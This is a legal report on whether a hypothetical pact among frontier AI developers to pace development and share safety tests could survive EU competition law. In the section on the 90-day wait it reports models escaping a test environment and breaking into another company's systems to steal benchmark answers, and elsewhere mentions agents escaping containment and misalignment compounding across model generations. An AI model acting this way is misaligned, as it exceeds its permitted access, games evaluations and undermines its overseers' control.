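# Proportionality and necessity tests in EU competition law, applied to joint AI safety rules

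## How a safety agreement between rivals comes before the test

EU competition law presumes that each company decides for itself how to act on the market. Rivals that agree on what they will charge, make or develop usually break that law. Some agreements are still lawful because they serve a public interest and restrict competition no more than that interest requires. To identify these, courts ask whether the restriction is suitable, necessary and proportionate, a method that EU judges borrowed from their case law on free movement between Member States. Most of the cases have concerned professional bodies and sports federations. In 2026 the same questions became pressing for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the leaders of four of them publicly supported slowing down together. A commitment to do so is a joint safety rule, meaning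 a rule that competing developers agree to follow for the sake of safety.

### The pacing calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the AI industry to cooperate on slowing its advances in favour of stronger safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei had written that it would help if the US government mediated such talks or at least enabled them, and that for this it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" from antitrust law, the American term for competition law. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The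 day after Altman's reply, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American counterpart of the EU prohibition. The plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. According to Stan, their complaint relies only on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they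 were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They allege that the rivals agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers get less for their money. They do not allege that the safety worries are fake. No ruling or further filing had been reported by early December 2026, and the case seems to be still at the complaint stage.

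The waiver has met opposition in Washington. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration dismissed the bid as digging a moat. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Whether anybody needs one is also disputed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put that question to the contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November.

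An American waiver would not bind a European court. The four companies also sell their models in Europe, where an agreement between them would come under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

### What Article 101(1) prohibits

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and concerted practices (coordination that falls short of an agreement) if they may affect trade between Member States and have as their object or effect the restriction of competition within the internal market. The treaty's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise among AI developers to delay training their next models comes close to that wording. An agreement that breaches Article 101(1) is automatically void unless it meets all four conditions for an exemption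 under Article 101(3).

An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the last word on what the treaty means, repeated this definition in July 2026 in *Case C-428/23* (2026), which lawyers call ROGON after one of the parties. The entity need not seek a profit, so a developer with a charitable parent or a public-benefit charter is an undertaking as long as it offers models on a market. A body that brings such companies together counts as an association of undertakings, even if it sells nothing itself.

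A safety agreement can avoid competition law at this early point in one way, but private companies cannot do it alone. Rules fall outside competition law if their author exercises public powers, or a regulatory power that a Member State has expressly conferred on it. In the second case, the author must also act in the general public interest and under the state's effective control. The German football federation failed on this in ROGON because the German government told the CJEU that it had given the federation no such authorisation. Developers that write safety rules on their own initiative are in the same position, even if a government approves of what they are doing.

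The words "object or effect" set out alternative tests, which a court applies in that order. A restriction by object is coordination so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects on the market. Cartels that fix prices, limit capacity or divide up customers are the standard cases. The CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (Case C-133/24, 30 April 2026) adds that other agreements between competitors can also qualify, including agreements that shut a rival out of the market, provided that they have a "manifest anticompetitive rationale". Courts must interpret the category strictly, examining the agreement's content, then its economic and legal context, then the aims it pursues from the standpoint of competition. It is not decisive that the parties meant no harm or had a worthy goal. If the agreement is not a restriction by object, the court turns to its effects, and it is a restriction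 by effect only if someone shows that it actually or potentially harms competition.

Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the UK. Its wording closely follows Article 101(1), but UK courts no longer have to follow new CJEU judgments.

### From a bar rule to a general test

A rule found to restrict competition by effect can still fall outside the prohibition in Article 101(1). In Wouters (2002), the CJEU reviewed a Netherlands Bar rule that forbade members, on grounds of professional ethics, to enter into partnership with accountants. The Court accepted that the rule was a decision by an association of undertakings and could distort competition, but upheld it. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, a blog post on the later case law, explains that Article 101(1) does not prohibit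 every limit on a company's freedom of action. A court must consider the context, and a rule falls outside the prohibition if its harm to competition is inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and goes no further than that objective requires. The bar's rule met that standard, and four years later the Court applied the same reasoning to the Olympic anti-doping rules in Meca-Medina. The public-interest test has been named after both cases since.

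For two decades the doctrine's reach stayed vague. Wolters Kluwer counted six Court of Justice rulings on it by late 2023. The Dutch competition authority did not rule out that companies could rely on it for agreements on sustainability standards, but found it "still insufficiently clear". The European Commission mentioned it in a footnote in its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Sustainability agreements resemble AI safety rules more closely than bar association rules do, because in both cases ordinary companies restrain themselves for a public good, with no profession or sport to regulate.

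In three judgments on sport on 21 December 2023, the CJEU ruled that the public-interest test is not available for a restriction by object. The Court presented this limit as implied by its earlier case law. The Wolters Kluwer post disputes that and calls the limit unnecessary, since judges could have treated the gravity of a restriction as one factor in weighing it. In a comment under the post, Steve Weatherill pointed to a 2017 judgment on Bulgarian lawyers' fees in which the Court had applied the test to decisions with the "object or effect" of restricting competition. He said that the Court had invented the limit in December 2023 and was now pretending it had always been the law. The criticism is persuasive as history, but both of the 2026 judgments repeat the limit as settled.

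### Two football cases

Tondela concerned a no-hire pact that Portuguese football clubs made during the pandemic. On 12 March 2020 the Portuguese league suspended its season with ten fixtures left in each of the top two divisions. On 7 April the presidents of the First Division clubs met the league's president and announced that no club would hire a player who had unilaterally ended his contract citing difficulties caused by the pandemic. Second Division clubs joined the next day. The Portuguese competition authority suspended the pact in May by an interim measure and, two years later, found that it restricted competition by object. The league and the clubs appealed, and the Portuguese court asked the CJEU for guidance.

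The CJEU found that the pact manifestly restricted something essential to competition in top-level sport, the freedom to recruit players from other clubs. It likened such no-poach agreements to the sharing of sources of supply, which the treaty lists as an example of an anticompetitive agreement. Under the ruling, a pact like this one is a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context gives specific reasons to decide otherwise. *Can a No-Poach Agreement Be Justified?*, a Clifford Chance commentary, interprets this as a presumption that the parties can rebut.

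The clubs could respond that the pact, although it restricted competition for players, protected competition on the pitch. A league table is meaningful only if the teams stay roughly the same through the season. Contracts were due to run out on 30 June, with matches still unplayed, and without the pact a rich club could have strengthened its squad and weakened a rival's by signing the rival's players. The CJEU told the Portuguese court that it could take this sporting aim into account and that the unusual circumstances of spring 2020 were also relevant, although a pandemic does not by itself justify an exception to Article 101(1). It left the decision on the pact to the Portuguese court.

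ROGON concerned rules rather than a pact, and the rules affected people outside the organisation that made them. In 2015 the German football federation (DFB), whose member associations include more than 25,000 clubs, introduced regulations on the use of players' agents. Agents had to register and submit to the rules of the federation, the league and FIFA, the world governing body. They could not take a share in a club's future transfer proceeds or earn commission on the transfer of a minor, and payments to them had to be disclosed. ROGON, a consultancy for footballers, challenged several of the obligations together with its founder and another agency. Because agents are not members of the federation, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether the public-interest test can cover rules on dealings with outsiders. It also asked whether each provision has to pass the test separately.

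On the first point, the CJEU answered that the test can apply even when a rule affects third parties. Such effects may be necessary where the federation has to regulate a whole sector in which clubs, players and agents depend on one another. On the second point, the court took a middle position, which matters a good deal for any agreement with several parts.

### The order of the questions

Put together, the two judgments give a national court a fixed sequence:

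1. Is the agreement a restriction by object? If it is, the public-interest test is unavailable and only Article 101(3) remains.
2. If it is not, does it restrict competition by effect? If it does not do that either, Article 101(1) does not apply and there is nothing to justify.
3. Does it pursue a legitimate objective, that is, a public-interest aim that is not in itself anticompetitive?
4. Is it suitable, meaning capable of achieving that objective?
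5. Is it necessary? It is if no other measure would be as effective while restricting competition less.
6. Is it strictly proportionate? The harm to competition must not be excessive for the objective and, in particular, must not eliminate all competition.

An agreement that fails any one of the questions loses the benefit of the test, and the party relying on the test bears the burden of proof. The wording of the fifth question is newer than Wouters, which referred to effects inherent in the objective. Clifford Chance reads the formula in Tondela as closer to the stricter standard of Article 101(3), so older cases may make the test seem easier to pass than it now is.

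An association was behind the conduct in both judgments. In Tondela the CJEU held that the test applies to any conduct by which an association and its members coordinate, whatever its form. It rejected the argument of the Portuguese authority and the Commission that the test covers only an association's formal decisions and so excluded the clubs' pact. Frontier developers that act through a trade body can therefore rely on the test even if they write nothing into the body's statutes.

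Companies without an association are in a less certain position. The general formula helps them because it refers to agreements between undertakings as well as decisions by associations, and the version in ROGON adds concerted practices. The Court's wording in December 2023 is less helpful. It described the test in terms of rules that a professional or sporting association adopts in pursuit of ethical or principled aims, which Wolters Kluwer saw as a possible obstacle to sustainability agreements. In Tondela, the Court also distinguished rules that a sporting body makes under its mission from a pact that clubs make among themselves, though it was discussing restriction by object, not who may invoke the test. A pact between four or five developers could come within the formula, but it would lack the backing of an association like a football league. Founding an association first would be an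 easy precaution, though a judge could still ask whether a body that exists only to host the pact resembles a bar association or a sports federation beyond its name.

### The example accord

This report uses an invented agreement, the example accord, to show how the test works on AI safety rules. No developer has signed or proposed it in this form. Its parties are several frontier developers that compete for customers in the EU. They adopt it through an association they founded for the purpose, and no Member State has given that association any regulatory power.

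- **Rule 1.** The signatories run shared tests on every new frontier model before release and send one another reports of safety incidents.
- **Rule 2.** They adopt a common capability threshold, a level of measured dangerous ability. A signatory whose model exceeds it may release the model only after putting agreed safeguards in place.
- **Rule 3.** A signatory waits 90 days before a model above the threshold helps to train its successor.
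- **Rule 4.** The signatories refuse to deal with developers who do not sign.

A court could assess these four rules separately or as one package. The CJEU took a middle course in ROGON. Provisions that pursue different objectives or produce distinct effects must be examined separately for proportionality, but splitting them would be artificial where they are inseparable or where some are merely ancillary to others. The CJEU added that how closely a provision relates to the association's main business does not decide the matter.

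The signatories would want the accord assessed as one indivisible safety system, so that the modest burden of Rule 1 makes Rule 4 look less restrictive. A challenger would want the rules assessed separately, so that it could attack the weakest. On the judgment's criterion, the challenger has the better case for most of the accord. Rule 1 works without the others. Rules 2 and 3 share a threshold, and Rule 3 makes no sense without one, but they affect competition differently. Rule 2 attaches conditions to a release, while Rule 3 holds back the next round of development even for a company that has met every condition. Rule 4 is the hardest to place. The signatories would call it ancillary because it is meant to keep the other rules effective, but it affects companies that agreed to nothing, and that distinct effect is enough to justify assessing it separately. ROGON only partly helps the signatories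 here. It confirms that effects on outsiders do not rule out the test, but the outsiders in that case were agents selling services to the clubs, whereas Rule 4 is aimed at competitors.

The analysis so far assumes that the public-interest test applies to the accord, and it might not. The test is unavailable for restrictions by object, however good their purpose, and a joint slowdown may be one. Rule 3 is the most likely to be treated this way, because frontier developers compete in large part on how soon their next, better model arrives, and the rule has them agree to delay it. That is hard to distinguish from limiting technical development. The delay is only 90 days and only dangerous models trigger it, but the Portuguese pact was also a response to exceptional circumstances, and the presumption still applied to it.

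It is also not obvious that the developers could rebut such a presumption as the clubs might. The CJEU treated the stability of squads as a pro-competition aim, and called that situation fundamentally different from one where the parties pursue aims that are perhaps legitimate but neutral for competition. Preventing a catastrophe looks like a neutral aim. It is a very good reason to wait, but that may count for little at this stage of the inquiry. The developers could argue that without a common wait, a company that takes its time over safety loses to one that does not, so the rule protects a form of competition in which careful companies can survive. This argument has some merit, but a judge may answer that members of ordinary cartels also want protection from rivals who would undercut them.

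The other three rules carry different levels of risk. Rule 4 could count as an agreement to exclude competitors, which the CJEU has said can have an anticompetitive object even outside classic cartels. Rule 2 is easier to defend because each signatory can still build what it likes and meet the safeguards as fast as it can, though the rule still controls what reaches the market. Rule 1 carries the least risk of the four, provided that the reports cover only safety and do not disclose prices or launch plans.

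Suppose a court has examined the accord's content, context and aims and found that none of its rules restricts competition by object, but that each does so by effect. The later stages of the test matter only on that assumption. The parties to a real accord could not rely on a court reaching those findings, especially for Rules 3 and 4.

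## Is preventing AI catastrophe a legitimate objective?

Once a court has found that a rule restricts competition by effect, it asks what the rule is for. The aim must be in the public interest and must not be anticompetitive in itself. That excludes aims that benefit only the parties. It also excludes aims that companies can reach only by competing less, such as stable prices, even if they sincerely believe that everyone gains.

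There is no closed list of legitimate objectives, so the accepted ones have to be drawn from individual cases. In Wouters, the CJEU accepted the proper practice of the legal profession, meaning that clients and courts can rely on a lawyer's independence and discretion. In Meca-Medina, it accepted fair sport, including equal chances and athletes' health. It accepted the quality of accountants' services in a 2013 case on compulsory training in Portugal, and road safety in API, a 2014 case on minimum haulage rates in Italy. In Tondela, it confirmed that the regular running of competitions is a legitimate aim, and is particularly important in football. In ROGON, it referred to the integrity of sporting competitions and accepted that rules on players' agents can serve it, since agents influence who plays for which club.

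A court's acceptance that an aim is legitimate does little to settle whether an agreement is lawful. In Tondela, the CJEU said that keeping competitions regular could "in principle" justify the clubs' pact, but it left open whether the pact's actual terms were justified. The Italian hauliers' rates failed even though road safety was a legitimate aim.

### Why protecting members' income fails

Purely economic aims do not qualify, a rule that comes from free movement law. In Verkooijen (2000), for example, the Court held that a wish to promote the national economy could not justify a Dutch income tax exemption limited to dividends paid by Dutch companies. A further reason applies in competition law. Companies that want to protect their income from rivals want less competition, so they cannot present the restriction as a side effect of some other goal.

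Cases on professional fees illustrate which objectives count as legitimate. According to ROGON, which cites earlier judgments on Italian geologists and Bulgarian lawyers, the public-interest test can in principle cover a profession's minimum fees. The geologists could defend minimum fees as a way to protect clients from careless cut-price work, but not as a way to guarantee geologists a decent living. Many professions may now be unable to use even the quality argument, because in January 2024 the Court held in Em akaunt BG that the Bulgarian bar's minimum fees were price-fixing and restricted competition by object.

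Frontier developers also have economic aims, such as recovering the cost of training runs, avoiding a price war or staying ahead of Chinese competitors, but none of these would count as a legitimate objective. It is also risky, though less obviously so, to argue that a common rule keeps careful developers from losing to hasty ones. That argument may help at the earlier stage, against a finding of restriction by object, but as an objective it sounds like a request to protect members from being undercut. It is safer to name the prevention of harm as the objective and use commercial pressure only to explain why no company can achieve it alone.

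### The case for AI safety

EU law recognises the protection of life and safety as a public interest. Article 36 TFEU allows Member States to restrict trade in goods on grounds that include public security and the protection of human health and life. In Bosman (1995), a case on football transfers, the Court of Justice held that private bodies can also rely on grounds of this kind, and that the scope and content of these grounds are the same whether a rule is public or private.

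EU legislators already treat the dangers of frontier AI as a threat to that interest. Article 3(65) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110 gives examples, including easier access to biological and chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Whether the risks are as grave as developers fear is a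 question of evidence, but a judge would find it hard to call preventing them a private concern.

The aim must also not be anticompetitive in itself. Developers could all stop their models from helping to build a biological weapon and still compete for every customer. But an agreement whose stated objective is "pacing the frontier" makes limiting technical development its purpose, and the treaty lists such limits among its examples of what is prohibited. Pacing can be defended as a means of preventing a catastrophe, but it is hard to defend as the objective itself.

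The developers could also point to support from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, she discussed the risks of advanced models in her State of the Union address. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing danger from self-improving models. She also mentioned incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. The Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026), includes a pledge to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that she set no date and named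 no companies.

The speech is useful to the developers because the Commission also enforces Article 101 and could not easily call the aim illegitimate after its president had endorsed it. But the speech does not exempt anyone from Article 101, and it does not bind the CJEU or national courts. In 2008, the CJEU held that Irish beef processors had restricted competition by object when they agreed to cut their industry's excess capacity by about a quarter, even though a task force set up by the agriculture minister had recommended a scheme of that kind.

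### Is "safety" too vague?

A challenger may object that almost anything can pass as safety. The API case gives this some support, since the Court complained there that the Italian rules referred to road safety only in general terms, with no link between it and the minimum rates. Developers can answer by naming the harms they want to prevent:

- **Biological misuse:** someone uses a model to make or spread a dangerous pathogen.
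- **Cyberattack:** someone uses a model to break into systems on which many people depend, such as hospitals or power grids.
- **Loss of control:** a model acts against the intentions of the people running it, and they cannot stop or correct it.

The 2025 code of practice that accompanies the AI Act requires the developers who sign it to assess all three of these categories, together with harmful manipulation, so the categories are not the industry's invention.

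Separating the harms makes it clear which rule of the example accord is meant to prevent which harm. Rule 1, on shared tests and incident reports, can help prevent all three. Rule 2 makes release conditional on safeguards, which suits biological misuse and cyberattack because those harms mostly arise when outsiders get hold of a model. Rule 3, the 90-day wait before a model helps to train its successor, mainly addresses loss of control. It does little against misuse, since a signatory could release the same model to the public on the first day of the wait if the Rule 2 safeguards were in place. Rule 4, the refusal to deal with non-signatories, is meant to secure compliance with the other rules and prevents none of these harms directly.

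### Mixed motives

Companies that want safety rules may also want protection from newcomers. The Trump administration reportedly voiced this suspicion when it called the AI companies' bid for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to make their market hard for others to enter. Expensive safety duties can have that effect.

EU courts infer a rule's aims from its content and context, rather than from what executives say they intended. In Tondela, the Portuguese court found in this way that the clubs' pact served both to restrict hiring and to keep squads stable. The CJEU accepted that approach when discussing restrictions by object, but a judge looking for a legitimate objective can use the same evidence. Good intentions are therefore not enough to justify a rule, though one that pursues a real public aim can still qualify if its signatories had a selfish motive. The Court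 nonetheless held in GlaxoSmithKline (2009) that authorities and courts may take the parties' intentions into account, so an internal email describing the 90-day wait as a chance to catch up with a rival would seriously weaken the signatories' case.

Most of the accord's content does not appear designed to shield the signatories from competition. Rules 1 to 3 burden only the signatories' own models, and Rule 3 even helps outsiders, who can keep developing while the signatories wait. Rule 4 is different because it lets the signatories slow down without falling behind companies that refuse to join. A judge who suspected a commercial motive would start with Rule 4 and might then read the other rules less generously. Details could also reveal such a motive. For instance, a threshold that exempted every model the signatories already sell would burden newcomers more than the signatories.

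### Should companies define the public interest?

Even if AI developers have a sincere and precise safety aim, they may seem the wrong people to pursue it. Competition law presumes that companies pursue their own business interests and leave protecting the public to public authorities. An EU court said this in 1991, when the nail-gun maker Hilti tried to justify excluding rival nails on safety grounds. In Tondela, the Court distinguished the clubs' pact from the rules of sporting bodies. Those bodies had missions that public authorities recognised, whereas a new association of AI developers would not have that recognition.

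The developers can reply that they only propose an objective and that the court decides whether it is legitimate. The International Olympic Committee had no state mandate for its anti-doping rules either, and the Court accepted the rules' aim without difficulty. The developers can add that their aim comes from the AI Act, which elected legislators passed. The Act is a much better authority than von der Leyen's speech, which is not fully independent proof of the public interest because she relied on the companies themselves. After citing the chief executives' call to slow down, she told the Parliament, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that the speech had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

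The developers do not all agree either. Stanciuc reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued the day before the speech that competition already gives labs an incentive to build safely. This is a serious argument against the need for joint rules, but it presupposes that safety is worth having.

The objection is stronger against the capability threshold than against the aim of preventing catastrophe. EU legislators have named the risks but have not decided what level of dangerous capability should bar a model from being released or from training its successor. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacks "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Signatories that set a threshold themselves are deciding something legislators have not, and a judge has good reason to ask what authority they have to do so.

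### How the wording changes the later stages

The signatories choose how to describe their objective, and the choice affects every question that follows. The more broadly they describe it, the easier it is to show that a rule helps, but the harder it is to show that nothing milder would do, because there are more alternatives to rule out. The table applies three descriptions of the objective to Rule 3.

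| Stated objective | Suitability | Necessity | Strict proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI safe | Easy to show, since almost any precaution helps a little | Hard to show, since many milder measures also make AI safer | Hard to judge, since nobody can say how much benefit to set against the delay |
| Preventing loss of control when a model helps to train its successor | The signatories must show that a 90-day wait lowers this particular risk | Easier to show, since only measures against the same risk count as alternatives | The court can weigh one grave risk against one delay |
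| Keeping dangerous models from training successors for 90 days | True by definition | True by definition | Not reached, since the aim is itself a limit on technical development |

The last description restates the rule as its own purpose, which makes the rule look indispensable. A court would still ask what the 90 days are for, and the signatories would have to answer with the description above it.

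Rule 4, the refusal to deal with outsiders, is even more sensitive to how the objective is worded. If the objective is "a common standard of safety across the industry", the refusal seems to advance it by pushing outsiders to sign. If the objective is to prevent a biological, cyber or loss-of-control catastrophe, the signatories must explain how cutting off a rival makes such a catastrophe less likely. The rival might sign, but it might instead carry on alone and lose access to the signatories' incident reports.

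The signatories would do best to state the accord's general objective as preventing large-scale loss of life or essential services through biological misuse, cyberattack or loss of control, and to say which of these three risks each rule addresses. But under ROGON, a court examines separately any set of provisions that pursues a distinct objective, so the more clearly the signatories tie Rule 3 to loss of control, the less they can use evidence about biological weapons to defend it.

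## Would the rule achieve its aim?

At the suitability stage, courts check whether a rule advances its objective. In ROGON, the Court of Justice of the European Union put suitability first among the three proportionality questions and described it as whether the means are "appropriate for ensuring the attainment" of the objective. In Wouters, the Court instead asked whether the restrictive effects were inherent in pursuing the objective, with no separate question about suitability. The word "inherent" still appears in the case law, but its role has changed.

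### How "inherent" changed its role

An effect is inherent in pursuing an aim if nobody can pursue the aim without causing it. The Netherlands Bar wanted its members to be independent and to keep their clients' secrets, while Dutch accountants had to certify accounts and had no comparable duty of secrecy. A rule that keeps the two professions apart necessarily stops firms from selling both services together. The Court accepted this effect because the bar "could reasonably have considered" the rule necessary for the proper practice of law, and it did not require anyone to measure how much independence the rule preserved.

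In December 2023 the Court applied the word "inherent" to the means instead of the objective. The means must now be "genuinely necessary", and if they have an "inherent effect" of restricting competition, that effect must not go further than necessary. Calling a restriction inherent therefore no longer helps to excuse it, since a 90-day wait, for example, inherently delays development whether or not it serves a purpose.

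The change is visible in ROGON. In June 2023, the German court still asked about effects inherent in the pursuit of the objectives. The CJEU's final ruling, three years later, lists suitability, less restrictive measures and disproportionate effects, and does not use the word "inherent".

In practice, the parties to an agreement now have to explain how it produces its result. In Tondela, the CJEU told the Portuguese court to make an "in-depth examination" of suitability, necessity and strict proportionality in the light of the parties' arguments and evidence. But a rule still doesn't have to achieve its aim completely. Anti-doping rules have never ended doping, and in ROGON the Court described suitable rules as "capable of attaining" their objective.

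### Consistency

Free movement law adds a second requirement. In Hartlauer (C-169/07, 2009), the Court held that a measure is suitable only if it genuinely reflects a concern to attain its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". The Austrian authorities had refused to let a German company open outpatient dental clinics because existing dentists already met the demand. Austria defended this check on demand as a way to plan health care and protect its social security finances. But dentists could open a group practice without any such check, even though group practices offered the same services and affected the system in much the same way. The Court therefore found that the Austrian law did not pursue its aims consistently.

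The Court has since applied the requirement to private rules under Article 101. RRC Sports, decided a week after ROGON, concerned FIFA's regulations for football agents. An agent could approach a player under exclusive contract to another agent only in the contract's last two months, while the existing agent could renegotiate at any time. White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* reports that the Court identified one non-economic aim, giving players a clear period in which to choose an agent, and found that FIFA did not pursue it coherently or systematically. The Court did not strictly need this finding, because it had already classified the rule as a restriction by object. The CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA's rules relating to agents* (2026), calls existing agents' exemption from the two-month limit an "undue advantage".

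According to White & Case, the Court was more receptive to FIFA's limits on representing several parties to one transfer and its cap on agents' fees, which it thought appeared appropriate for preventing conflicts of interest and protecting inexperienced players. It left the national court to check for less restrictive alternatives. A rule seems to pass the suitability test fairly easily if it has a sensible connection to its aim and no unexplained gap.

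The signatories of the example accord can bind only themselves, so they cannot close every gap. A state, by contrast, can regulate all dentists, and FIFA can regulate nearly everyone in professional football. In Petersen (2010), an age discrimination case, the Court considered a German rule that barred dentists over 68 from the public insurance scheme. The rule was inconsistent as protection for patients, because German legislators had chosen to let dentists outside the scheme practise at any age. The accord's signatories have not chosen to exempt Meta, and trying to force it to wait would restrict competition more. Consistency in a private agreement should therefore mean that the signatories leave no unexplained gaps in their own conduct.

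Rule 3 of the accord has at least one loophole, because the wait applies only when a model helps to train *its own* successor. Rule 2 still allows the signatory to release the model during the wait, so another signatory could become a customer and use it from the first day to help train its own next system. Two signatories could do this for each other, and the danger would be much the same as if each had used its own model. The drafters could close this loophole by applying the wait to any frontier training by any signatory.

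The rule would also have to define "helps to train". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic's models were already writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase by June 2026. A definition that includes ordinary coding would make the rule much more restrictive than it appears, but if the rule covers only a few formal training tasks, a signatory could comply while the new model does most of the work on its successor.

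### The 90-day wait, link by link

Rule 3 is meant to prevent loss of control. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an Anthropic essay on the mechanism: rare cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. A wait can interrupt this only if three things are true:

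1. The wait gives the developer time to test the model.
2. The tests find faults that matter.
3. The developer fixes those faults, or keeps the model out of training, before the model helps to build the next one.

The first link is uncertain because the rule does not require anyone to use the time for testing. Rule 1 requires shared tests before release, but a developer that keeps a model for internal use may never release it. A signatory could comply with Rule 3 by leaving the model idle for three months. The signatories would also have to explain why they chose 90 days, for example by showing how long a full set of tests takes. Without such a basis, a round number would look like a bargain between competitors.

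The evidence for the second link is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The testing brought out dangerous behaviour before one of the two models was released. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to Nolan, so a developer can run a revealing test and be slow to understand the result. Nolan adds that misalignment may not appear until a system has more autonomy or capability, in which case even careful tests during the wait would miss it. Testing can still be useful, and a court should not demand that it find every fault, but given these limits the signatories need examples of faults that took weeks to find.

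Rule 3 is weakest on the third link. A developer does not have to know how to repair a model, since it can stop using it. OpenAI said that it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model after the Hugging Face incident and restricted researchers' access to it. But under Rule 3, a signatory that discovers a serious fault on day 40 may still let the model train its successor on day 91. Felstead describes a scheme without this defect, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes only when the danger has been investigated and reduced and the model meets defined safety thresholds. Such a pause ends when the problem is solved, but it could last much longer than 90 days, which would count against it later in the test.

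### Developers outside the accord

Meta is the most obvious company missing from the proposal to coordinate on pacing. Mark Zuckerberg declined to join in September 2026, citing liability and competition, according to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft had not publicly accepted the proposal either, although Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the industry's shift towards safety responsible. Views inside Meta may differ, since its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*. However, that letter asked for government help in building the means to slow down and did not ask any company to slow down yet.

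A challenger could quote Anthropic against the signatories. Felstead reports that Anthropic conceded in its essay that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" and warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. An accord among several leading developers would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The value of a rule that covers only some developers depends on how the others react. Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers each run an independent 1 per cent risk per year of losing control of a model. The chance of at least one loss of control in a year is about 4.9 per cent. If four developers sign and the 90-day wait halves their risk, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. The fifth developer's risk would have to triple to cancel the gain. That could happen if it took the lead and acted recklessly,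 but anyone challenging the rule would have to explain why 90 days would make such a difference.

Felstead cites a finding by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a developer that continued working for 90 days could have systems that complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. This is close to the most an outsider could gain on the signatories in one wait, because the signatories' staff and older models could continue working on the next system. However, the wait recurs with every new model above the threshold, so the lost time could add up over several generations.

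Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone can download and run them, and their makers cannot impose a wait on everyone who has a copy. These models add to the risk of loss of control, but they do not cancel any reduction in risk that the signatories achieve with their own models. For misuse, an attacker can choose the least protected model, so one freely available model with the same dangerous ability could defeat most of the purpose of Rule 2, the safeguards before release. Until such a model exists, the safeguards still delay misuse. Rule 1 depends least on how many companies take part, since a shared test can expose a fault in a signatory's model whatever other companies do.

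The signatories might also race in other ways, such as buying more chips, hiring more researchers or stopping training just below the threshold. Rule 3 does not need to prevent all of this, because its aim is to keep untested models from shaping their successors, and ordinary competition does not conflict with that aim. Stopping training just below the threshold is a weakness only if several slightly weaker models can together do the work that the rule forbids a single stronger model to do.

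### Ribera and the case for competition

In September 2026 the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said that competition itself reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. She also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Her view of competition seems somewhat at odds with Ursula von der Leyen's support for pacing in the same month. It matters because Ribera oversees the Commission department that would investigate an accord.

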